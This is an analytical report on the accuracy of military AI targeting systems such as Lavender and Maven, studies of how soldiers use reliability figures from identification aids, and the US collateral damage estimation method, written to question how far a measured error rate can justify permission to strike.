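The Lavender figure comes from *‘Lavender’*, an investigation by Yuval Abraham that +972 Magazine published on 3 April 2024. Abraham spoke to six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. All had served in the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023 and had worked with AI that generated targets.

By their account, Lavender learned from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It then searched for the same traits, such as patterns of communication, in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost every person a rating from 1 to 100, and people whose rating passed a threshold became potential targets.

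At first, officers used the ratings only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found it was right about their affiliation with Hamas 90% of the time. The officers said the army then gave sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists. They no longer had to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the software had picked someone. For suspected junior militants, the only check on identity was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target.

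If this account is accurate, it is the clearest public example of an army turning a measured rate directly into a permission. Sampling people whom Lavender had already selected was a strength, because the 90% figure then estimates the chance that an identification is correct, which most test reports leave out. A random sample of several hundred is also large enough to estimate average accuracy. With 30 errors in 300 cases, the confidence bounds on the error rate would be roughly 7% and 13%.

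Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of them were wrongly marked, and the bounds on that rate give about 2,600 to 4,800. These figures don't show how many people died because of an error.

### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject the officers' account. In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), they deny that they use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one, and describe Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources".

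*The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024; last updated 19 October 2026) describes the procedure more fully. An analyst must identify each target, an authorized intelligence officer must approve the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. No one may be treated as a target solely because he is in the database. The document gives no accuracy figure.

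By the IDF's account, there was never a blanket permission, and a 90% figure would have described only one of the analyst's sources. But the IDF cite written procedures, while the officers described what people did in the first weeks of the war, so the procedures could be genuine and the officers still right.

+972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture by the commander of an Israeli military data science centre, who described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decisions. He doesn't name Lavender in the quoted passages, but his description is hard to reconcile with the claim that the IDF make no such predictions.

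The 90% figure has little independent confirmation. The Guardian's report, archived by the AI Incident Database, relies on the same six officers. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, concluded that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims unless the IDF give them access to the systems.

### What the 90% left out

The first difficulty is what "correct" means. Staff reportedly checked whether people were affiliated with Hamas, which also governed Gaza and employed police officers and civil servants. The IDF's own definition treats a person as a lawful target only if he belongs to an organized armed group or takes a direct part in hostilities. A source who had worked with Lavender's developers told +972 Magazine that the developers used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data.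 If the staff who checked the sample used the term as loosely, they would have counted civil defence workers as correct results, and more than 10% of the people marked would not have been lawful targets.

The threshold also changed. An officer said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". A hypothetical example shows how this affects a sample average.

| Rating | People | Militants among them | Share correct |
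|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |
| 80–89 | 10,000 | 8,500 | 85% |
| 70–79 | 17,000 | 10,200 | 60% |

With the threshold at 80, the list has 20,000 names and is 90% correct, which leaves 2,000 wrong names. Lowering the threshold to 70 expands the list to 37,000 names, 8,800 of them wrong, and reduces accuracy to 76%. A random sample drawn at the higher threshold contains nobody from the bottom row, where two people in five are civilians, so the 90% figure doesn't apply to attacks on people in that row.

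The errors also fell on some groups more than others. According to the officers, Lavender sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who shared a name and nickname with a militant. One officer told Abraham that most of the mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. Checking that the target was male would catch a phone passed to a wife, but not one passed to another man. The average does not show this pattern, but staff who knew about it could have required a check on who was using the phone. That would have taken longer than 20 seconds, but it would have addressed the main known source of error.

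Conditions also changed during the war. The officers said people in Gaza constantly changed phones, lost them or passed them on. A 2021 book by the commander of Israel's intelligence unit 8200 describes a similar machine and lists frequent changes of phone and address among the traits that could raise a person's rating. Those habits may indicate a militant in peacetime, but displaced families also have them during a war. If Lavender relied on such traits, its error rate probably rose after the October 2023 sample. The IDF say they regularly update the database and verify its data, which might have offset some of the rise.

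Finally, the 90% figure covers only the identity of the marked man. It doesn't show whether he was at home when the bomb fell or who was with him. A later section covers the numerical limits that armies set on expected civilian deaths.

Two of the officers defended relying on the average. One trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a fair point, since people under that strain also misidentify targets and nobody has published their error rate. The other argued that a junior militant did not justify an officer's time. That argument is weaker, because a low-value target also makes an attack less beneficial. By the threshold formula used earlier for aircraft, an order that permits attacks at 90% certainty implies that the harm of killing a wrongly identified person is at most nine times the benefit of killing a militant. At 60%, it is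 at most one and a half times the benefit. One officer called the junior militants "garbage targets", which suggests he saw very little benefit in killing them. These ratios also leave out the harm to anyone else in the house.

### Maven's 60%

The US Department of Defense founded Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes two things that news reports often call "Maven". One is a set of recognizers that find objects in images. The other is Maven Smart System, a platform built by the software company Palantir, which shows the recognizers' output on a map with many other kinds of intelligence. An accuracy figure for a recognizer therefore doesn't measure the accuracy of the platform, let alone that of the strikes people plan with it.

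The best-known figures for Maven's accuracy come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Air Force Times repeated them in March 2026, reporting that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy falls below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The Air Force Times article doesn't give the type of object, the number of images or the version of the software.

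Two figures for Maven are better than one, because users can see from the second that accuracy falls in a specific condition. But the 60% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the images came from bad conditions. Suppose the overall figure includes those images and accuracy on them was exactly 30%.

| Share of images from bad conditions | Accuracy in good conditions |
|---|---|
| 10% | 63% |
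| 25% | 70% |
| 50% | 90% |

A recognizer that is right 90% of the time in good weather and 30% in bad could be useful under an order that limits it to good weather. One that is right 63% of the time even on a clear day would instead need a person to check its output in any weather.

"Accuracy" is also ambiguous. A figure of 60% could mean that the software found 60% of the real targets and missed the rest. It could also mean that the software correctly identified 60% of the objects it reported, and that the other 40% were wrong reports that could lead to an attack on the wrong object.

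The comparison with human analysts doesn't settle whether to use the software, because a recognizer that is worse than an analyst can still help in a search. If the figures are shares of real targets found, and people and software miss targets independently, together they would find about 94% of the targets. There is some evidence that they don't always miss the same ones. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson said that Maven had picked up people in drone video whom human screeners had not seen. The software would still be a poor replacement for the analyst, and combining the two would also combine their false reports.

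### Jungle, snow and open sea

Location can change a recognizer's performance as much as weather can. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's 2026 book on Project Maven, reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The algorithms also performed poorly with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Losing a turret changes a tank's outline, and it separately raises the question of whether the tank should still count as a target.

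These figures can go out of date as the software improves. Manson told Bateman that when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American staff gathered new satellite images and had engineers retrain the algorithms overnight, using the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv, after which the software began to find Russian vehicles. An order that barred the software because of its early performance in Ukraine might have been outdated within weeks. Fresh evidence would also be needed before a permission based on the retrained version could cover using the software in the Philippines.

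Manson also described how planners think about a possible war with China. If commercial ships have had time to leave an area of sea, commanders may accept software that can detect a vessel but not identify it. Britain apparently reasoned similarly about Brimstone in the Libyan desert. The permission would likewise depend on the area actually being empty of civilians and the force's own ships.

Ukrainian developers face the opposite problem, because most of their targets are hidden. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. He considers it effective in large offensives where targets are in the open. His company still requires an operator to command the final attack in both situations. This protects against false targets only if the operator can see well enough to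 notice the mistake, and it doesn't help the recognizer find more targets.

### The Air Force recognizer that was confident and wrong

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of experimental target-recognition software. According to the Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the software performed well on data from a sensor that was looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from a different sensor that was looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead, and it was right about 25% of the time, although its confidence was 90%.

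The viewing angle, the sensor and the number of missiles all changed in the test, so it doesn't show which of them caused the drop in accuracy. People often cite it as evidence of the effect of a new viewing angle. The angle alone could have been enough, since the radar experiments of Liu and colleagues found similar drops when only the depression angle changed. Simpson gave the 25% figure in a public talk without stating the number of trials, so it is only a rough figure.

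The 25% is a rate that testers measure by comparing the software's answers with the correct ones, whereas the 90% is a score that the software calculates from the image alone. A typical neural network divides 100% among the classes it was trained on, according to how strongly the image matches each. If it was trained on only three kinds of missile, it has to divide the whole 100% among those three, even when the image shows a water tank.

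Engineers call a score calibrated when it matches the measured rate of correct identifications, so about 90% of the objects scored at 90% should be identified correctly. Testers can check this by grouping results by score and counting the errors in each group, and engineers can then adjust the scores to match. The adjustment requires images whose contents are already known. Users would most like a score in untested conditions, but scores are least trustworthy there because the adjustment holds for the conditions in those images and may fail in others.

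This is a serious problem for any order that relies on the score. If an order allowed crews to fire whenever the recognizer's score was at least 85%, it might have worked as intended in the first set of conditions. In the second, it would still have allowed firing on an average report, even though three out of four reports were wrong. By the threshold formula, firing with a 25% chance of being right makes sense only if a wrong engagement does less than a third as much harm as a correct one does good.

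A safer order would require a check that testers had measured the recognizer with that sensor and at that angle before the score was used. The system can record the sensor and angle automatically. Simpson blamed the failure on the wrong training data and said the Air Force should continue to develop such software. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot cited in the article, explains that too much training data from one sensor or viewpoint makes software brittle, or unable to cope with conditions outside a narrow range. Gathering better data is difficult because Chinese and Russian missile launchers are much harder to photograph from every angle than pedestrians.

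Lavender's rating from 1 to 100 was also a score. A rating of 80 could be read as an 80% chance that a person was a militant only if someone had checked how many people with that rating were militants. The reported sample was used to measure accuracy for everyone above a threshold as a group, so it could not show the chance that a person with a particular rating was a militant.

### What officials disclosed about Maven in 2025 and 2026

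Maven has spread quickly since Bloomberg published its figures. Maven Smart System had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to CSIS, and more than 100,000 by September 2026, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). CSIS also reports that the United States used the platform to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran.

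Officials have mainly presented Maven's success in terms of speed. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House committee in May 2026 that Maven had cut the time needed to synchronize targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours (Stanley (2026)). CSIS cites an exercise series in which about 20 people using the platform matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. CSIS concludes that the platform can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but its evidence covers speed and staffing and includes no error rates.

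The missing error rates matter more as the system gets faster. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson found that the system's capacity rose from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 after the Pentagon added large language models, and she warned that people were becoming less able to cross-check. At 5,000 targets a day, even a 1% error rate would produce 50 wrong targets, which a reviewer would have to find among 4,950 correct ones.

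On 9 March 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven Smart System a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. The order covers a platform that displays the output of many recognizers, some presumably much better than others. Unlike the approval the Israeli officers described, the order doesn't authorize anyone to attack what the software identifies. Any limits on using particular recognizers in snow or jungle would have to come from other orders, which are not public.

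Congress has been asking about the controls. At a Washington hearing on 16 September, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An accurate recognizer would not remove this concern, which is about the people who review the output. In October, Oliverio reported that congressional auditors had found the office overseeing responsible use of military AI had filled only three of its ten posts as of February (2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn were still proposing questions for lawmakers to ask about AI targeting and the safeguards against civilian harm (2026, *Questions for Congress*).

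The Pentagon may already have much of the data it needs. CSIS says analysts use the platform to confirm or correct the labels that recognizers attach to objects. If the system stored each decision with the sensor, place and weather, staff could calculate how often analysts rejected a label in each condition. These rates would leave out objects that the software missed, and they would understate labeling errors if hurried analysts accepted wrong labels. Careful reviewers could correct for the second problem by rechecking a random sample.

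### A strike that followed a Maven detection

At least one deadly strike reportedly followed a detection by Maven's recognizers. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha in Syria. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters hit the vehicle, killing two men and severing a third man's right arm. The survivor later told NPR that they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

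A test would have counted the detection as a success, because there was a vehicle. If the survivor's account is true, the mistake was about who was inside, and a person made that judgement during a raid. The software still contributed, because without the detection the commander might never have considered the vehicle. A recognizer that finds more objects gives people more decisions to make, so wrong attacks can increase even if neither the software nor the people become less accurate.

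*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a version of the same investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, also examined Somalia and found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm to civilians there. US strikes and civilian deaths in Somalia rose after Maven arrived in December 2017. Bureau of AI's summary of the investigation, *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, notes that policy changes contributed to the rise, so the casualty figures can't show how accurate the software was.

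## Experiments on telling soldiers how reliable an identification aid is

Defenders of simple orders often argue that soldiers could not make good use of error rates. Psychologists have tested parts of this claim for more than twenty years, mostly in simulators and with small groups. The results depend heavily on which figure people receive and whether they can check the aid's report for themselves.

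### Two thresholds for one gunner

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) describes a rational operator who looks at an object, receives the aid's classification and decides whether to fire. He needs less evidence of his own to fire when the aid reports a target and more when it doesn't. The gap between these two evidence thresholds depends on the aid's error rates, and both thresholds also depend on the base rate of targets and how serious each kind of mistake is.

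Suppose one vehicle in five is an enemy, and the force wants 80% certainty before anyone fires. The aid identifies 80% of enemy vehicles as enemy on all terrain. It also misidentifies civilian vehicles as enemy, 10% of them on open ground and 40% at the tree line. The last column shows how many times more likely the gunner's own view must be if the vehicle is an enemy than if it is civilian to reach 80% certainty.

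| Situation | Chance of an enemy before the gunner looks | Strength of evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 20% | 16 times |
| Open ground, aid reports a target | 67% | 2 times |
| Open ground, aid reports nothing | 5% | 72 times |
| Tree line, aid reports a target | 33% | 8 times |
| Tree line, aid reports nothing | 8% | 48 times |

Suppose the gunner sees a long, barrel-like shape. It is visible on 80% of enemy vehicles and on the 20% of civilian vehicles that carry pipes or poles, so it is four times as likely on an enemy vehicle. Combined with the aid's report, the shape raises the chance of an enemy to 89% on open ground, which justifies firing, but to only 67% at the tree line, which does not. A gunner who knows only that the aid is permitted can't determine that the same evidence justifies firing in one place and not in the other.

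Douer and Meyer assume that the operator fully knows the aid's abilities and that his evidence is independent of the aid's. The second assumption is doubtful when both use the same thermal image.

The rates are much less useful to someone who has no information beyond the aid's report. If 70% of reports are correct and the crew can't tell which, it should act on all of them or none, depending on how harmful a mistake would be. People sometimes follow such an aid about 70% of the time instead, which makes them right in only 58% of cases. A yes or no from someone who has already made that calculation is better for this crew than a percentage.

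### Disclosing the rate

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) ran the best-known test, reported in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*. In a simulation, 24 participants had to decide whether to shoot at figures that might be enemies. They did this both without an aid and with a simulated rifle-mounted device that queried transponders on friendly soldiers' helmets. A "friend" answer was always correct. An "unknown" answer could mean an enemy, a neutral person or a friend whose transponder had failed. The aid was 67% reliable in one condition and 80% in another, and the researchers told half the participants how reliable it was in each condition.

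The informed participants adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately to the aid's reliability than the others did. This is good evidence that people can use a reliability rate when they are told it. But better reliance on the aid doesn't necessarily mean fewer friends shot, because a person who shoots more often at "unknown" figures will hit more enemies and also more friends with broken transponders.

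An aid's reliability can change during a patrol, so a briefing beforehand may not be enough. In *Beyond Identity*, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) displayed the aid's reliability as either a pie chart or a mesh pattern, and either combined it with the aid's answer or showed it separately. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately when its reliability and answer were combined, and when reliability appeared as a mesh rather than a pie chart.

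Hollands, of Canada's defence research agency, also described work on an automatic target detector in Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*. When the researchers told participants about the detector's bias, the participants became more likely to identify targets in line with it. Participants detected targets much better with the detector than without it, whatever its bias. But following a bias more closely helps only if the bias suits the situation.

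Other attempts at disclosure failed. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) told people in a flight simulation what share of real faults their monitoring aid caught, and performance did not improve. Users may have needed a different figure, the chance that a given report is correct, which is what Wang and colleagues disclosed. In another Canadian experiment, players used a display of friendly soldiers' positions, and a 10-second delay in updating it made it far less effective, whether or not they knew about the delay. Players who knew about it still did not know where a soldier had moved in those 10 seconds.

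The way an aid's reliability is worded also affects how well people understand it. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) gave 48 physicians the data needed to work out the chance that a patient with a positive test was ill. The physicians were right in 10% of cases when the data came as probabilities, and in 46% when they came as counts of patients. Telling soldiers "Of 24 vehicles reported, 8 will be civilian" is therefore better than giving them a detection probability and a false target rate. Most answers were wrong even with counts, so a staff should do the calculation before the briefing.

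### When users write their own rule

Some people turn a reliability rate into a blanket rule without being ordered to. Manzey and colleagues (2014) had participants run a simulated chemical plant with an alarm that was right between 10% and 90% of the time. When participants could not check the alarms, most either followed at least 90% of them or ignored at least 90%. Participants consistently ignored alarms only when half or fewer were real. When participants could check, this all-or-nothing behaviour largely disappeared, except when the alarm was least reliable.

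This result weakens the case for leaving the decision to the crew. A crew with no time to check will probably settle on its own permission or ban, and may set the threshold between them near 50%, well below the 95% that the cost formula gave for area defence against aircraft. The result also supports giving crews the means to check, since a rate is most useful to people who can act on their doubts.

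### A display that made soldiers less cautious

The US Army has tested whether soldiers benefit from seeing a live estimate of how likely a figure is to be an enemy. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) reports data from 29 of the 36 active-duty soldiers recruited. In virtual reality, a figure walked towards each soldier along a street, wearing friendly camouflage, enemy camouflage or a blend of the two. The soldiers also had to watch nearby windows for civilians. In one condition, a simulated aid only drew a box round the figure. In the others, it also showed the estimate, either as a bar or as a row of ten dots.

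Gardony and colleagues expected the estimates to improve accuracy, with the dots working best. Neither display changed the overall error rate much, but both appear to have changed which errors soldiers made about distant figures. The table covers distant figures in unblended camouflage.

| Display | "Enemy" answers that were wrong | "Friendly" answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Box only | 18% | 38% |
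| Box and bar | 39% | 39% |
| Box and dots | 33% | 37% |

When the screen showed only the box, soldiers were careful about calling anyone an enemy. Gardony and colleagues attribute this caution to the soldiers' training in avoiding friendly fire. When the screen showed an estimate, soldiers were no longer cautious at long range. At short range, where they could see the camouflage well, they stayed cautious whatever the screen showed.

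The soldiers relied on the simulated estimate most when the figure was farthest away, which was also when it was least accurate, though it is reasonable to rely on an aid when one's own view is poor. The bar and dots showed a score for one figure, not how often such scores were wrong at that distance. Wang's informed participants had something closer to an error rate, which may be why they did better.

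The percentages are imprecise, with the 95% range for wrong "enemy" answers running from 6% to 34% with the box alone and from 20% to 47% with the dots. The game awarded points to encourage quick decisions, and soldiers answered in 3.3 seconds on average, compared with 15.7 seconds in an earlier version. With more time, they might have regained some of their caution.

### False alarms, misses and the gunner's attention

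A single reliability figure also doesn't show whether an aid's errors are mostly false alarms or misses. Researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting when the aid gives an alert, from reliance, which means relaxing when it doesn't. False alarms mainly reduce compliance and misses mainly reduce reliance, although in some experiments false alarms reduced both.

Chen and Terrence (2008), in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, tested imperfect targeting aids for the US Army in a simulated armoured vehicle. Participants searched for targets as gunners while handling a ground robot and answering messages. An aid showed them the direction of hostile targets with a visual marker and vibrations. One version was prone to false alarms and another to misses.

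Which version did more harm depended on the gunner. Participants who rated themselves as good at controlling their attention did worse with frequent false alarms, while those who gave themselves low ratings did worse with frequent misses. Engineers trade false alarms against misses when they set the score threshold, so no single threshold suits every crew. A commander can't write a separate order for each gunner, but a unit could let gunners train at more than one setting and record which one each gunner uses best.

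In their previous experiment, Chen and Terrence used a reliable aid. It improved gunnery, but gunners noticed fewer of the neutral targets, which the aid did not mark. An aid can therefore make gunners less likely to notice bystanders even if it never reports one as a target.

They also cite a review by Wickens and Dixon, which found that aids less than about 70% reliable were worse than no aid. That figure could serve as a rough warning for a staff looking at a test cell with 60% accuracy. It is not a safe limit for firing, because it comes from tasks such as monitoring aircraft systems and does not reflect the consequences of a mistake.

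*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003) reports a live-fire test of reliability itself. Twelve military police soldiers fired rifles fitted with an identification aid while wearing goggles that dimmed their sight by varying amounts. The aid was fully reliable in some runs and 60% reliable in others. Its reliability greatly affected how many friendly targets the soldiers engaged, though how much depended on how well they could see. It had no significant effect on how many enemies they missed.

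### Cadets and newer AI aids

No public experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated Wang's design with soldiers and a modern recognizer. The closest is a survey experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had done the same task earlier.

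The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than the public's, in that they were less prone to accept its advice too readily or dismiss it too quickly. Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain this, but say they can't prove it. The cadets were volunteers from one course, fewer than half of those invited finished the survey, and they differ from the public in more than training. Still, the comparison makes it harder to argue that soldiers are especially likely to obey a machine.

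Kahn and colleagues also cite a finding that people over-trust an aid more often when its accuracy is consistently high than when it varies. If so, soldiers who have used a recognizer that performs well for weeks in the desert will be poorly prepared for its errors in the first village. Too little trust can also be deadly. By their account, the combat system aboard the Vincennes correctly identified the Iranian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down.

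Civilian studies of AI advice disagree on the effects of disclosing reliability. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reviews earlier work in which people trusted a model more when researchers stated a higher accuracy, though the effect depended on the accuracy they then observed. In a loan-prediction task, stated accuracy had no significant effect on reliance. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that showing the AI's confidence helped people follow its correct advice and resist its incorrect advice. This contrasts with the virtual-reality result, perhaps partly because the confidence figures differed in quality.

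Soldiers would have trouble correcting a misleading reliability figure through experience. Unlike a laboratory participant, who may find out within seconds whether the aid was right, a gunner who destroys a distant vehicle may never learn what it was.

### How often people misidentify vehicles

If a force bars a recognizer, its soldiers must identify targets themselves, and they also make errors. In the virtual-reality experiment, soldiers misjudged 27% of figures in unblended camouflage and 48% of those in an almost even blend, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They misjudged 40% of figures that started far away and 30% of those that started nearer. These averages include the trials with threat estimates. The error rates would probably be lower for a soldier who could wait, because the game was rushed.

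Exercises are more realistic but produce poorer statistics. In *Is That T-72 Friendly?*, Melfi and David describe training at a US-run centre in Germany where allied units use the same Soviet-designed vehicles as the mock enemy. In one exercise, American observers and helicopter crews repeatedly targeted friendly Czech T-72 tanks. In another, Combined Resolve 25-01, an American brigade had more than 40 misidentification incidents, several of which involved friendly armoured personnel carriers reported as hostile.

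The second figure is a count of mistakes that doesn't include how many vehicles the brigade identified. Forty mistakes would be an error rate of 10% if it identified 400 vehicles, but only 1% if it identified 4,000. The total also doesn't show how many mistakes endangered friendly forces, how many let an enemy pass, or how far away the vehicles were, and it depends on how closely the trainers were watching. The count therefore shows that mistakes are common enough to need training, but not whether people are better or worse than software. The 84% reported for human analysts in the comparison with Maven has a similar weakness, because the images used are unknown.

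Melfi and David report that in recent exercises at the training centre, AI tools could distinguish only broad categories such as "tracked" and "wheeled". Such a tool would have correctly labelled every Czech T-72 as tracked, but that would not have helped anyone decide whether to fire. Melfi and David advise commanders not to rely on automation for positive identification. They want drone operators to train on drone images, since the current test uses mostly front and side views, and a second person to confirm a target before anyone fires. As with second checks on aircraft, the second person helps most when they have a different view or other information, such as where friendly units are.

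### Speed, training and accountability

Speed is the best argument for a simple order. Nobody can combine a false target rate with a traffic estimate in three seconds, and the evidence from the physicians suggests that many people couldn't do it in three minutes. The gunner therefore shouldn't have to calculate. But a staff could work out the permissions for open ground and the tree line beforehand, so the need for speed doesn't justify giving the gunner the same permission in both places.

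The training argument has less support. Wang's participants used a reliability figure after a short briefing, and the cadets' results suggest that education may help people judge advice. Neither experiment shows that soldiers would remember a dozen rates under fire. They might remember two or three conditions in which the aid often fails, especially if they have practised with examples of its mistakes.

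Accountability is harder to settle. A plain order makes it easy to see who broke it, and a soldier with a list of percentages could defend almost any shot. However, an order can also put the blame on someone who had little influence over the result. Douer and Meyer measure influence by the share of the uncertainty about the final action that remains once the aid's verdict is known:

responsibility = H(X|Y) ÷ H(X)

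The operator's responsibility is H(X|Y)/H(X), where X is his action, Y is the aid's classification, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains about the action once the classification is known. The ratio is 0 if the operator always follows the aid, and 1 if his action is unrelated to the classification. Suppose the aid classifies half of all objects as targets, and the operator follows 95% of its classifications, for targets and non-targets alike. H(X) is then 1 bit and H(X|Y) is 0.29 bits, so his responsibility is 29%.

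This measures the operator's influence rather than the quality of their judgement, since an operator who ignored the aid and tossed a coin would score 1. It still supports Douer and Meyer's criticism of policies that only require a human in the loop. If a crew doesn't know the aid's error rates and has no time to check, whoever approved the aid for those conditions has made much of the decision. A written order that names the conditions would record that person's judgement.

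### What fits into seconds and what takes hours

A gunner can use a warning about the present conditions, such as "at the tree line, two reports in three are civilian vehicles", and an instruction about what to do next. A second observer or a closer look helps the gunner more than a more precise error rate. The results of Neyedli and colleagues suggest that the warning should appear on the same display as the aid's answer. Software can trigger it from data the system already records, such as range or sensor angle.

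A commander or planner has time to consider error rates by test cell, confidence bounds, the expected traffic and the choice of score threshold. Developers have begun to build displays for these users. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* describes a digital map that shows how uncertain the software is about each target's identity, either as a label or as a dot that gives details when the user hovers over it. The simulation pauses at decision points so that researchers can assess users' understanding. Such pauses suit a headquarters better than a gun turret, and officers at a headquarters can still change the order.

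## Collateral damage estimates: permissions that depend on numbers

Military staffs already do this kind of calculation for another risk. Before many air and artillery strikes, trained US analysts estimate how many civilians near the target the weapon could kill or injure. The estimate helps determine which weapon a unit may use, what time of day it may attack, and who must approve the attack. Permission is therefore graded by explicit numerical limits. Directive 3000.09 does not set such limits for recognizers.

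### Which version is current

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), an instruction numbered 3160.01, set out the method. The Joint Chiefs revised it in 2012 and 2015. According to Defense Daily, a trade publication, the commands that run US operations around the world use a later, classified version, 3160.01C. The description below follows the 2015 revision, version B, which appears to be the newest public text. Some details may have changed since.

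The estimate is one step in joint targeting, the procedure by which US staffs choose targets, match weapons to them, obtain a commander's decision and assess the results. The Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)*, a briefing from 2009, presents the two together. In the 2015 text, the method comes down to five questions:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
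2. Are there civilians, protected sites or environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon or method of attack spare them and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties is the attack likely to cause?
5. Would the harm be excessive compared with the military advantage, and does a higher commander need to decide?

### The five levels

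Analysts answer these questions in up to five levels. Levels 1 to 4 rely mainly on distance. For each weapon or class of weapons, a table gives a collateral effects radius, within which the risk to civilians is above the method's limit. The analyst draws this radius around the target, usually on an aerial or satellite image. If nothing civilian is inside it, the estimate is "low" and the unit may strike under that level's conditions. Otherwise the estimate is "high", and the analyst moves to the next level and considers a narrower choice of weapons.

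| Level | Question | Main data | What a "low" result permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Could any conventional weapon endanger civilians here? | Target outline, list of protected sites, images | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2 | Could any precision-guided weapon? | Target outline or exact aimpoints | Precision-guided weapons only |
| 3 | Could this particular warhead and fuze? | Distance to the nearest civilian object | That warhead and fuze |
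| 4 | Could this warhead damage nearby buildings if it explodes underground or inside the target? | Types of building nearby | That warhead, usually with a delayed fuze |
| 5 | How many civilians would it kill or injure? | Floor area, estimated population | A strike at hours when the estimate is within the limit |

Level 1 also includes checks that don't depend on distance. The analyst confirms that someone has identified the target and that the rules of engagement allow an attack on it. The analyst then checks whether civilians also use the target and whether a strike could release chemicals or cause a flood. If the newest image is at least 90 days old, the analyst must tell the commander about the added risk.

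Strikes with unguided bombs or artillery skip Level 2. If an outdoor site such as a park or a group of tents lies within the Level 3 radius, the strike needs a Level 5 casualty estimate, because Level 4 assumes civilians are inside buildings that give some protection from fragments.

Passing at a higher level leaves the attacker less freedom. A delayed fuze, for example, protects bystanders but may do less damage to the target. The Joint Chiefs describe the method as a balance between the risks to civilians, the mission and friendly forces.

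### The probability behind a hazard distance

For Levels 1 to 3, the radius is based on a person standing unprotected on open, rolling ground in a summer-weight uniform. Outside the radius, that person should have less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. Level 4 sets a 1% limit for blast damage to buildings. The text describes this limit in one place as less than 1% structural damage and in another as less than a 1% probability of structural damage, which are different quantities.

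The radius also allows for misses. Planners combine two errors, each stated as a distance that covers 90% of cases:

total error = √(delivery error² + target location error²)

If 90% of bombs land within 6 metres of the aimpoint, and the target's true position is within 8 metres of the recorded one 90% of the time, the total error is 10 metres. If the warhead's fragments are dangerous out to 100 metres, the radius becomes 110 metres. (These distances are invented.)

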